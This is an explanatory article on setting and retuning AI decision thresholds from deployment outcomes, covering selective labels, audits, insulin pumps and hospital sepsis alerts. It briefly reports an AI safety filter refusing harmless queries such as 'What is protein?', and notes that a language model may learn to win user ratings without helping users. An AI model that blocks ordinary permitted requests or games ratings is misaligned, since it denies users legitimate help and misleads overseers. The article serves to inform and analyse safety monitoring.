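# Tuning AI decision thresholds from real-world outcomes, and how the feedback can erode safety limits

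## How a decision threshold is set and what happens when its results reset it

Many AI systems score each case and act when the score is high enough. The score at which a system acts is its decision threshold. A hospital program estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a certain level. A social network scores how likely each post is to break its rules and removes the highest-scoring posts. A filter in front of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, scores each request and refuses those that look dangerous.

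Operators rarely leave the threshold fixed. They collect deployment data, meaning records of what the system did in real use and what followed, and use it to adjust the threshold or retrain the model that produces the scores. The changed system then generates the next batch of records, creating a feedback loop. This loop lets operators correct a system that worked in the laboratory but performs poorly in practice. However, some errors are never recorded, and a loop that uses only recorded errors can make a system more dangerous while all of the operator's metrics improve.

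A system of this kind can make two types of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert or action when nothing was wrong. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous case on which the system did not act. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the system catches. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of the system's alerts or actions that were correct. An operator can calculate precision from the alerts alone, but calculating sensitivity requires a count of all dangerous cases, including those nobody flagged. A safety constraint is a limit that tuning may not cross, such as a maximum dose or a minimum sensitivity.

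### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

A lower threshold brings more false alarms and fewer misses, and a higher one does the reverse. The standard way to choose between them is to compare costs. Suppose a false alarm costs *c*, a miss costs *m*, correct decisions cost nothing, and a case has probability *p* of being dangerous. Acting on the case costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, because the action is wasted whenever the case is harmless. Leaving it alone costs *pm*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *pm*, which rearranges to

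*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, then *c* = 1, *m* = 19 and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a doctor who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 false positives for each true positive. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the unit can be dollars, hours or deaths. The rule also explains why it can be right to act on an unlikely danger. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

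An earlier version of the rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer worked out threshold probabilities for testing and treating patients in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula with *B* in place of *m* and *H* in place of *c*. So *m* measures only the harm that acting would have prevented, not the whole harm of the disease.

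*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Based on rates of death and severe complications, it assigns a harm of 95 to an undetected cancer, 15 to a detected and treated one, and 5 to unnecessary surgery. Detecting and treating a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%.

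The rule requires calibrated scores and agreement on how bad each kind of error is, and both are hard to get. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases scored at 20% turn out to be dangerous. Van Calster and colleagues report that when clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. More patient data would not have resolved this disagreement, because the clinicians were weighing harms, not estimating risks. For this reason, Wynants and colleagues argue that the threshold is not part of the model. They also warn against choosing the threshold that produces the fewest errors in a dataset, because doing so treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, usually without anyone noticing.

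### Four groups of cases

In this constructed example, operators tune a system's threshold from its own results. The system screens 4,000 cases in four groups of 1,000, with risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The groups contain 50, 100, 200 and 400 dangerous cases, or 750 in total. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the system acts on every case at or above the threshold. A miss counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

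| Threshold | Alerts | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Sensitivity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 750 | 3,250 | 0 | 18.75% | 100% | 3,250 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 700 | 2,300 | 50 | 23.3% | 93.3% | 3,250 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 150 | 30% | 80% | 4,250 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 350 | 40% | 53.3% | 7,250 |

Raising the threshold from 5% to 10% makes no net difference. It removes 950 false alarms and adds 50 misses, which also count as 950 because each miss is weighted as 19 false alarms. The cost rule predicts this for a group exactly at the break-even point. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% does net harm, because it removes 900 false alarms but adds 100 misses, equivalent to 1,900 false alarms. Going from 20% to 40% is worse again, with 800 fewer false alarms and 200 more misses.

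Over the three threshold moves, precision more than doubles and the number of alerts to investigate falls by three quarters. Total cost also more than doubles, but an operator who sees only the alert log can't see that increase and has no reason to stop moving the threshold.

In effect, the operator has changed how much worse a miss is than a false alarm without deciding to. The cost rule can be run backwards to convert any threshold into a ratio of costs: 5% implies that a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, 10% implies 9, 20% implies 4 and 40% implies 1.5. Some people may well hold those values. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) describes a cancer for which a missed case does four times the harm of an unnecessary procedure, so 20% is the correct threshold there. With *m* = 4, the example system's total cost would be 2,000 at a 20%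 threshold and 3,250 at 5%, so raising the threshold would be a mistake only if the operator still believes that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise an improvement.

The trade-off looks similar in real data, but less steep. When Wynants and colleagues raised the threshold for ADNEX from 6% to 20% and then 50%, precision rose from 64% to 76% and then 85%. Sensitivity fell from 98% to 93% and then 76%.

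False alarms also create pressure to raise thresholds. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined monitors that watch AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) for unsafe behaviour. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, depending on the monitor and the dataset. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and people who receive many false warnings stop responding to them. Still, a false-alarm share of about half does not show that a threshold is too low, because that share is an average over all alarms, while the cost rule concerns the least risky case that still triggers one. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule allows an alarm on a case that has a 19 in 20 chance of being harmless.

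### Why the misses go uncounted

The operator in the example has a problem called selective labels. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when the decision about a case determines whether anyone learns its outcome. Staff investigate alerts and record what they find, but no one investigates a case that did not trigger an alert, so the dangerous cases the system misses are not logged.

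Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar problem from work for a small-loans company, which had repayment records only for applicants its officers had approved.

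The hidden error in these two cases is the opposite of the one in the four-group example. Courts and lenders see their misses when defendants abscond or loans go unpaid, but they never find out which people they refused needlessly. Tuning on those records would push them towards more refusals. An alert system records its false alarms but not its misses, so tuning on its records pushes it towards fewer alerts. In general, tuning on recorded outcomes tends to increase whichever error goes unrecorded.

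A publicized miss can reverse the pressure on a threshold. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI faced criticism for not reporting the shooter's ChatGPT activity to the police, and a Canadian minister instructed the company to strengthen its safeguards. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, who expects more users to be wrongly flagged as a result. However, a single notorious case provides little evidence of how often the system misses, so adjusting a threshold in response to such cases makes it depend on publicity.

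In D'Amour's account of the loan data, it was easy to evaluate a rule stricter than the loan officers', because the company already knew how the additional borrowers it would have rejected had behaved, but it was impossible to evaluate a more lenient rule. Similarly, an operator with a 10% alert threshold can foresee the effect of raising it to 20%, because the log already shows that 100 of the 1,000 cases in the 10% group were dangerous. After the change, the operator stops receiving new records for that group. If the group's risk later doubles, the alerts won't show it, so the operator will lack the evidence that might justify lowering the threshold again.

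No analysis of the alerts alone can determine how many cases the filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any filter that passes some items on for review and discards the rest. Their argument compares two possible worlds with identical reviewed items, in one of which every discarded item is relevant. A procedure that uses only the reviewed items must give the same answer in both worlds. To be reliable in both, that answer must allow for the possibility that every discarded item was relevant. In the four-group example, the alert log at the 20% threshold is equally compatible with 0, 150 or 2,000 misses.

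### Counting the misses with an audit sample

The remedy is for reviewers to examine a random sample of the cases the system did not flag, called an audit sample, and count the dangerous ones. At the 20% threshold, 150 of the 2,000 unflagged cases (7.5%) are dangerous, so an audit of 200 should find about 15. Because the audit covers one in ten unflagged cases, multiplying 15 by ten gives an estimate of 150 misses. The alert log contains another 600 dangerous cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 600 out of 750, or 80%.

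Chance makes the estimate rough. About 19 audits in 20 would find between 8 and 22 dangerous cases, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 73% and 88%. That is still precise enough to reveal a serious loss of sensitivity that the alert log does not show at all. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) builds the same weighting into an algorithm for supervising AI decisions. The algorithm sends an expert a small random share of the decisions that look trustworthy, and scales up each error found there by the inverse of the chance of checking it.

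An audit that finds no dangerous cases doesn't rule them out. If reviewers check *n* random cases and find none, the standard bound that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use gives 95% confidence that the dangerous share is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 200 checks this is about 1.5%, so as many as 30 of the 2,000 unflagged cases could still be dangerous. Halving the bound takes about twice as many checks, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no valid audit can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. Audits therefore need many checks where dangerous cases are rare.

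Their second warning, which applies directly to feedback loops, is that labels used to choose a threshold cannot also be used to certify it. An operator who tries several thresholds on one audit sample and keeps the highest one that passes will tend to pick one that did well in that sample by luck. Each new round of tuning needs a fresh audit, unless the operator lists the candidates in advance and uses wider error bounds that cover all of them at once. The main results in both papers also assume that the reviewer is always right, which is a strong assumption for questions such as whether a conversation was a real threat.

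An audit supplies missing outcomes, but recorded outcomes can also be misleading. The system's own actions may change them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) points out that a successful warning leads to treatment, so the patient does well and the warning looks mistaken. The feedback loop may also run on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using health-care cost to stand in for health-care need. User ratings are another proxy, and a language model may learn to win good ratings instead of helping users.

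### A floor under sensitivity

Suppose the operator of the four-group system must keep sensitivity at 90% or above. Sensitivity is 93.3% at the 10% threshold but falls to 80% at the 20% threshold. Tuning therefore stops at 10%, after the harmless first move and before the ones that do harm, provided that someone runs the audits that measure sensitivity. The operator can still reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays at or above 90%. Statisticians call minimising one type of error while capping the other a Neyman–Pearson problem.

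Van Calster and colleagues object to floors of this kind. They write that a demand for 90% sensitivity sounds reasonable but has no basis in decision analysis, because it can imply very different thresholds depending on how common the disease is and how well the model separates sick from healthy patients. Suppose the four-group example also included 20,000 cases with a 1% risk, 200 of them dangerous. A 5% threshold would then catch 750 of the 950 dangerous cases, or 79%. To reach 90%, the system would have to flag about 10,500 of the new cases to find 105 dangerous ones, which is 99 false alarms for each catch when the agreed costs justify 19.

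The objection is sound when an operator chooses a threshold once, with reliable risk estimates and a settled view of how much each kind of error matters. In a feedback loop, however, the operator revisits the threshold repeatedly, using records that show mainly the false alarms. A floor gives the operator something to check without reopening the argument about how much a miss matters every time the alert log looks bad. It is probably sensible to derive the floor from how much each kind of error matters and the current mix of cases, and to recalculate it when the mix changes.

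Precision is just as sensitive to the mix of cases. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days, and its team tracks how many patients staff must screen to find one true case, which is the inverse of precision. According to Davis and colleagues, the monthly median was 19 in the first year. It rose to 136 after the hospital extended the model to a much broader group, but was only 22 in the original group. An operator who raised the threshold to restore the old figure would have been correcting a fault the model did not have.

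### Changing the threshold, the model or the limit

Operators can tune three different things, and reports of an "improved" system often leave it unclear which one they changed.

Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. It can only trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse, and how good that trade is depends on how well the scores separate cases that should be flagged from those that shouldn't. In the agent monitors that Yan and colleagues studied, true and false alarms had similar scores and were mixed throughout the ranking, so no threshold could separate them cleanly.

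Changing the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, alters the scores themselves and can reduce false alarms while adding far fewer misses. If a better model splits the 20% group in the example into 500 cases at 2% and 500 at 38%, and the threshold stays at 10%, the system raises 490 fewer false alarms and misses only 10 more dangerous cases. Total cost falls from 3,250 to 2,950, and sensitivity is 92%, still above the floor.

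Anthropic's work on the filters around its model Claude Fable 5 was partly a change of this type. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when the model launched in June 2026, the filters were so cautious that asking "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the rules of its biology filter and updated the training data, after which the filter blocked 85% fewer harmless queries, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. That figure measures only false alarms. The rewritten rules may also have changed what the filter treats as dangerous, which is different from recognising danger more accurately.

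Retraining can also do damage that goes unnoticed if the threshold stays the same. After a period at a 20% threshold, the example system's log contains no dangerous cases from the 5% and 10% groups, because nobody checked those groups. If the developers treat the lack of recorded cases as proof of safety and retrain on that log, the new model will score both groups near zero. Moving the threshold back to 10% would then restore none of the lost alerts.

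The third possibility is to change the safety limit. Lowering the floor from 90% to 80% immediately makes the 20% threshold acceptable, but it doesn't improve the system. The change can be justified, for instance if false alarms turn out to cause more harm than expected, but the justification has to come from a judgement about harms, which deployment data can inform but not replace. It also matters who makes that judgement, because if the team that has to work through the alerts can lower the floor by itself, it will do so as soon as the floor becomes inconvenient.

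## Insulin pumps that adjust their own dosing within fixed limits

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can lower glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and illness.

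Automated insulin delivery systems adjust insulin doses according to their effect on glucose. A sensor worn on the body measures glucose, software calculates a dose every five minutes, and a pump delivers it. The 2026 paper *Transitioning to Omnipod 5* notes that major international guidelines now endorse these systems as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes.

Insulet's Omnipod 5 and Beta Bionics' iLet bionic pancreas are two insulin pumps that adjust their own dosing within fixed limits. Each has a fast feedback loop that sets every dose from the latest glucose readings, and a slow one that revises the user's baseline doses from the records of recent days.

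### The fast loop and the slow loop

Omnipod 5 uses a disposable pump, the Pod, which sticks to the skin and lasts up to three days. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), the software uses the current glucose reading and its trend to predict glucose an hour ahead, and compares the prediction with the user's target every five minutes. The pump gives extra insulin if the prediction is too high, and less or none if it is too low. It always pauses insulin delivery when the last reading was below 60 mg/dL.

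These adjustments start from an hourly baseline, the adaptive rate. A rate of 0.6 units an hour, for example, means 0.05 units every five minutes before any adjustment. The slow loop recalculates this rate at each Pod change, using the user's total daily insulin over the last few Pods. A new user has no history, so the software estimates the first rate from the background doses the user and doctor programmed, and puts an extra cap on the first Pod's adjustments.

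The iLet needs only the user's body weight to start, and it adapts more of its settings. According to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), a guide for clinicians, one algorithm sets background insulin, another adds correction doses when glucose rises well above target, and a third sets meal doses. Instead of counting carbohydrates, users announce breakfast, lunch or dinner and say whether the amount is usual, more than usual or less than usual.

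The slow loop adjusts the meal doses. After each announced meal, the software adds up the meal dose and any corrections over the next four hours, and it aims for future meal doses to cover 75% of that total. For example, if the pump gives 6 units at breakfast and another 4 in corrections, the total is 10 units, so the breakfast dose moves towards 7.5. Once it gets there, corrections should come to about 2.5 units and the dose stops changing.

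### What adapts and what stays fixed

The makers' guides give most of the limits below. The iLet's 72-hour cut-off comes from ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators.

| | iLet | Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts automatically | Background doses for each of the day's 288 five-minute steps; strength of corrections; breakfast, lunch and dinner doses | Adaptive rate; maximum automated dose |
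| Stays fixed | At most 3 units per five-minute step from sensor readings; background rate of at most 0.045 units an hour per kg of body weight; at most 24 units per meal dose | Pause when the last reading was below 60 mg/dL |
| User can change | Target: 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL | Target: 100 to 150 mg/dL; meal doses |
| No sensor data | Uses background doses saved over the last 7 days and asks for fingerstick readings; stops after 72 hours (48 in the first week of use) | After 20 minutes, gives the lower of the adaptive rate and the programmed background rate |

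The iLet's dose limits are safety constraints outside the learning loop. They are based on body weight, and Beta Bionics warns clinicians that adaptation can't override them. If someone enters a weight that is far too low, the pump may be unable to bring down high glucose, and a person has to correct the entry.

Some of these limits are loose, however. The iLet's cap of three units every five minutes allows 36 units an hour. In Omnipod 5's main trial, participants aged 14 to 70 had been using an average of 0.61 units per kg per day, or about 37 units for someone weighing 60 kg. The cap alone would let the iLet deliver almost that person's full daily amount in an hour. It protects against a single large dosing error, but not against an error that persists. To limit persistent errors, the iLet also allows for insulin still acting from earlier doses, cuts delivery as glucose falls and blocks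 corrections for an hour after a reading below 60 mg/dL. The last two rules work only if the sensor readings are accurate.

Unlike the 60 mg/dL pause, Omnipod 5's maximum automated dose may change with each new Pod, because the software sets it from the user's recent daily insulin. A growing child may need the maximum to rise. But higher dosing can also raise the maximum for later dosing, so this limit can't be relied on to stop a gradual upward drift.

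If the pump has delivered the maximum for too long and glucose has barely responded, an alarm prompts the user to check glucose with a separate meter and look for a leaking Pod. A similar alarm sounds if the pump has paused insulin for a long time with little effect on glucose. In newer Pods, that alarm also suspends normal automated dosing until the user responds.

When sensor data stop, Omnipod 5 can fall back on a rate that a person chose. The iLet has no manual mode, so it relies on the doses it has already adapted. It also generally stops adapting, because Beta Bionics requires at least 70 fingerstick readings in 24 hours before those readings can change the stored doses. Users need a backup supply of insulin for when the pump stops.

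### The 2022 iLet trial

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports the main trial of the iLet. The trial enrolled 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 US centres, with 219 randomly assigned to the iLet and 107 to continue their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose sensor. It lasted 13 weeks, and its main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months.

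HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the usual-care group. The adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 0.6). The iLet group spent 2.6 more hours a day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual target range.

The researchers also checked whether the iLet increased the time users spent below 54 mg/dL. They set a non-inferiority margin of 1 percentage point, meaning that the iLet could be worse by up to that amount and still pass. This generous margin allowed an extra 14 minutes a day, whereas the median participant started at about 3 minutes a day (0.2% of the time). The iLet passed easily, with a confidence interval that ruled out an increase of more than about half a minute a day.

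Severe lows, in which a person is too impaired to treat themselves, are rarer and harder to compare. Russell and colleagues recorded 17.7 per 100 participant-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care, or about ten events against three over 13 weeks. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.39), but there were too few events to rule out a real increase in risk.

No one in either group had ketoacidosis. The US device regulator, the FDA (2023), reviewed a larger set of 440 participants, including some who used a faster-acting insulin in the iLet. It reported two cases of ketoacidosis among iLet users, both related to failures of the infusion set (the tubing and cannula that carry insulin into the body).

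The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from adaptation, because it compared the whole iLet system with usual care and had no group using an iLet with adaptation switched off. About 30% of the usual-care group already had partly automated pumps. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used such a pump before the trial, the difference in HbA1c grew to 0.6 points, which suggests that automation accounts for at least some of the benefit. The improvement appeared within four weeks and then held steady. The pump may have adapted quickly, or adaptation may have added little.

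Unlike the usual-care group, the iLet group also received glucose and ketone meters and instructions for dealing with failed infusion sets. To isolate the effect of adaptation, a trial could give everyone the same pump and freeze the baseline doses for half of them after the first couple of weeks.

The trial was also short for a system that the FDA summary describes as capable of lifelong adaptation. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covered four randomised comparisons, all lasting 13 weeks. According to the NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management*, people in the usual-care group later switched to the iLet for 13 weeks and improved by a similar amount. This supports the original result but provides little evidence about slow drift over several years.

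### Results in everyday use

Omnipod 5 has more evidence from everyday use. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, describes a 12-month analysis of almost 70,000 users. Median time in the target range was 61% for users aged 2 to 17 and 66% for adults, and time below range was 1.2% and 0.9%, respectively. The review also reports a randomised trial of adults in which Omnipod 5 users spent 61% of the time in range, compared with 44% for the control group.

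*Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (Stimson, Strachan and colleagues, 2025) followed 353 adults in Edinburgh who used the system. Time in range rose by 16%, and HbA1c fell by 3 mmol/mol, or roughly 0.3 percentage points. The study had no control group, and only 268 people had sensor data from both before and after they started using the system. Like the iLet trial, it measured the whole system, so it can't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of automation.

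Insulet has also used deployment data to change a setting for all Omnipod 5 users: the lowest glucose target they can select. According to Innolitics, which summarises FDA clearances, the company used records from 32,332 users to support lowering it from 110 mg/dL to 100 mg/dL. It tested simulated patients against the records and extrapolated to predict results at the lower target. A lower target means more insulin, so it may reduce high glucose levels but cause more low ones. The pump can't make this change itself. The FDA had to clear the new target, and each user has to select it.

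### Why glucose works as feedback

A glucose sensor records both kinds of error, unlike the alert log in the four-group example. Too much insulin tends to produce a low reading and too little a high one, and the readings continue whether or not the pump has acted. The iLet's software assumes that insulin in the blood peaks 65 minutes after a dose, so a bad dose usually shows up the same day. Glucose is also a close proxy for health, since very high and very low levels are themselves dangerous.

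The slow loop also addresses a problem with hospital warnings, where successful treatment can make a correct warning look mistaken. If a breakfast needs 10 units of insulin and the pump delivers them, glucose may be normal four hours later. Because the iLet records the dose, its software doesn't treat the normal glucose as evidence that the user needed less insulin.

Eating can hide a dosing error, though. If the pump gives too much insulin and the user eats a snack to prevent a low, the sensor may never record one. If the user eats too much, glucose rebounds, and the pump gives corrections and counts the extra insulin as part of what the meal needed. Beta Bionics warns that this works against lowering the meal dose. It also advises clinicians to ask how often users eat to prevent or treat lows, which can reveal errors that don't appear in the glucose record.

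### Where the loop fails

The most direct threat is a sensor that gives wrong readings. Insulet warns that falsely high readings can lead to too much insulin and fatally low blood sugar, while falsely low ones can stop insulin for long enough to cause ketoacidosis. Some of these errors are predictable. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Omnipod 5 in type 2 diabetes says that people taking hydroxyurea should not use the software, because the drug can make sensor readings falsely high. The loop cannot detect such an error on its own, because the same sensor guides the dose and measures the result. Checking with a separate meter provides an independent measurement, much like an audit sample.

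Meals are another weak point, because both systems depend on the user to report them or request a dose. If the user misses an entry, the fast loop responds only after glucose has begun to rise. A false entry can do more lasting damage. For example, an iLet user with a 7.5-unit breakfast dose might announce breakfast without eating, to get more insulin. If no corrections follow, the software records that breakfast needed only 7.5 units and moves the dose towards 5.6. The user will then get too little insulin at real breakfasts until the dose recovers. ADCES warns that using announcements in this way also raises the risk of low glucose.

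Neither slow loop can keep up with a sudden change in insulin needs. Beta Bionics says the iLet may take 24 to 48 hours to adjust to an illness or a new drug such as a steroid. Omnipod 5 updates its adaptive rate only at Pod changes. Between changes, its fast loop can respond, but only up to a maximum based on the user's previous insulin needs.

A pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so even a correct response can come too late. In the trial that supported the FDA's type 2 diabetes decision, one participant requested a meal dose that was too large for the food eaten. The software stopped insulin an hour later as glucose fell, but the participant still had severe low blood sugar.

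Faulty equipment can corrupt the records as well as the treatment. In 2026 Insulet recalled Pods with torn internal tubing, which could leak insulin inside the Pod, sometimes without an alarm. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice lists 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April. A second correction, for tears in the cannula, covered about 7 million Pods, with 24 reports of serious events and no deaths.

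These were manufacturing defects, but they matter for adaptation because a pump may record insulin that never reached the body. As a safeguard for meal doses, the iLet at its usual target does not use a meal to adapt its dosing if glucose is above 200 mg/dL at the start or four hours later, since the infusion set may have failed. Omnipod 5 bases its adaptive rate on total insulin delivered. If that total includes leaked insulin, a run of faulty Pods could make the next working Pod start with too high a rate. This is a possible consequence of the design, but the FDA notice describes only under-delivery.

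Some Tandem Mobi pumps, made by Tandem Diabetes, were the subject of a November 2026 recall. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Stopping insulin is the right response to falling glucose but dangerous when glucose is normal or high, so a pump has no single action that is safe whenever something seems wrong.

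## Hospital warning scores: changing the alert threshold after false alarms

Unlike an insulin pump, which acts on its own readings, a hospital warning score can only alert staff, so its value depends on whether they respond. Staff respond less when they receive too many false alarms, which gives hospitals a safety reason to raise the alert threshold. But a higher threshold leaves more deteriorating patients without an alert, and hospitals have differed widely in how much they knew about those patients before raising it.

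### From score to alert

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, makes two widely used scores. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates the risk of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. The Epic Deterioration Index covers decline from any cause. It predicts calls to the rapid response team (critical-care staff who visit patients on ordinary wards), transfers to intensive care, cardiac arrest and death. The Hospitalist describes the index as the most frequently used system of its type.

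*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the index works at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group. Every 15 minutes, the software combines 31 items from each patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, into a score from 0 to 100. Scores below 30 are green, and those from 30 to 59 are yellow. When a score reaches 60, it turns red and the software notifies the rapid response team by phone.

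Hospitals can also limit alerts without changing the threshold. RWJBarnabas blocks notifications for patients who already receive intensive or comfort care, and for those who had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. Duke University's hospitals use software for their own deterioration model that similarly silences a patient's alerts for six hours after each page, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. This prevents repeat alerts without raising the score needed for a first one, but a patient who gets worse again during those six hours won't trigger another.

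These rules address alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less as alarms multiply. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Slow responses can harm patients. In sepsis, each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

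Libnanews' *At the hospital, an AI alert is not enough to detect sepsis* describes a study of TREWS, a rival sepsis system, at five hospitals. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, patients' adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when staff did not. The study was observational, so staff may have confirmed alerts faster for patients who would have done better anyway.

Because of alarm fatigue, a higher threshold can sometimes help more patients even though the software catches fewer dangerous cases. In the four-group example, the system catches 700 dangerous cases at a 10% threshold and 600 at 20%. If staff act on 80% of alerts at the lower threshold and 95% at the higher one, they reach 560 and 570 dangerous cases respectively. If they act on 90% at the lower threshold and still 95% at the higher one, they reach more cases at the lower threshold, 630 compared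 with 570. A hospital that raises its threshold to reduce fatigue therefore needs to measure how often staff respond before and after the change, because the number of alerts alone can't show whether the change helped patients.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

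In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. These figures imply that about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The researchers could count the misses because they checked all the hospitalisations for sepsis, not only those with an alert.

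When Becker's Hospital Review asked about the false alarms, an Epic spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. By that account, the Michigan result was partly due to a threshold that nobody had tuned locally. Tuning the threshold could have helped the hospital reduce either false alarms or missed cases, but not both at once.

The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of how well scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, which is too close to chance for any threshold to give both few misses and few false alarms.

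Even correct alerts may come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in 2023, again with a threshold of 6. The model flagged 2,253 encounters with sepsis and missed another 3,180, so by a simple count it caught 41% of cases. When the researchers counted only a six-hour window for sepsis, sensitivity was 14.7% and precision was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

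One reason is that the model used signs of what doctors already suspected, such as antibiotic orders. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up study of 77,000 hospitalised adults, in which the model appeared accurate if the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. A hospital that tunes its threshold on such records will credit the software with cases its doctors had already found.

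The number of alerts can also change when the threshold does not. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, keeping the threshold at 6 and allowing one alert per patient per day. Between the third week before and the third week after, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of hospital patients fell 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

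The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The nurses were right about the volume, but a larger share of the alerts was not necessarily false. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the researchers did not measure accuracy. Pausing the alerts had the same effect as setting the threshold above every possible score. That may have been sensible if the nurses could not act on the alerts anyway, but nobody knew how many useful warnings the pause removed.

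A pandemic is an extreme case, but slower changes can have the same effect. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose precision fell and false positives rose over time. As with Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model, the cause may be a change in the patients, and a new threshold would not fix that.

### The version that replaced it

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

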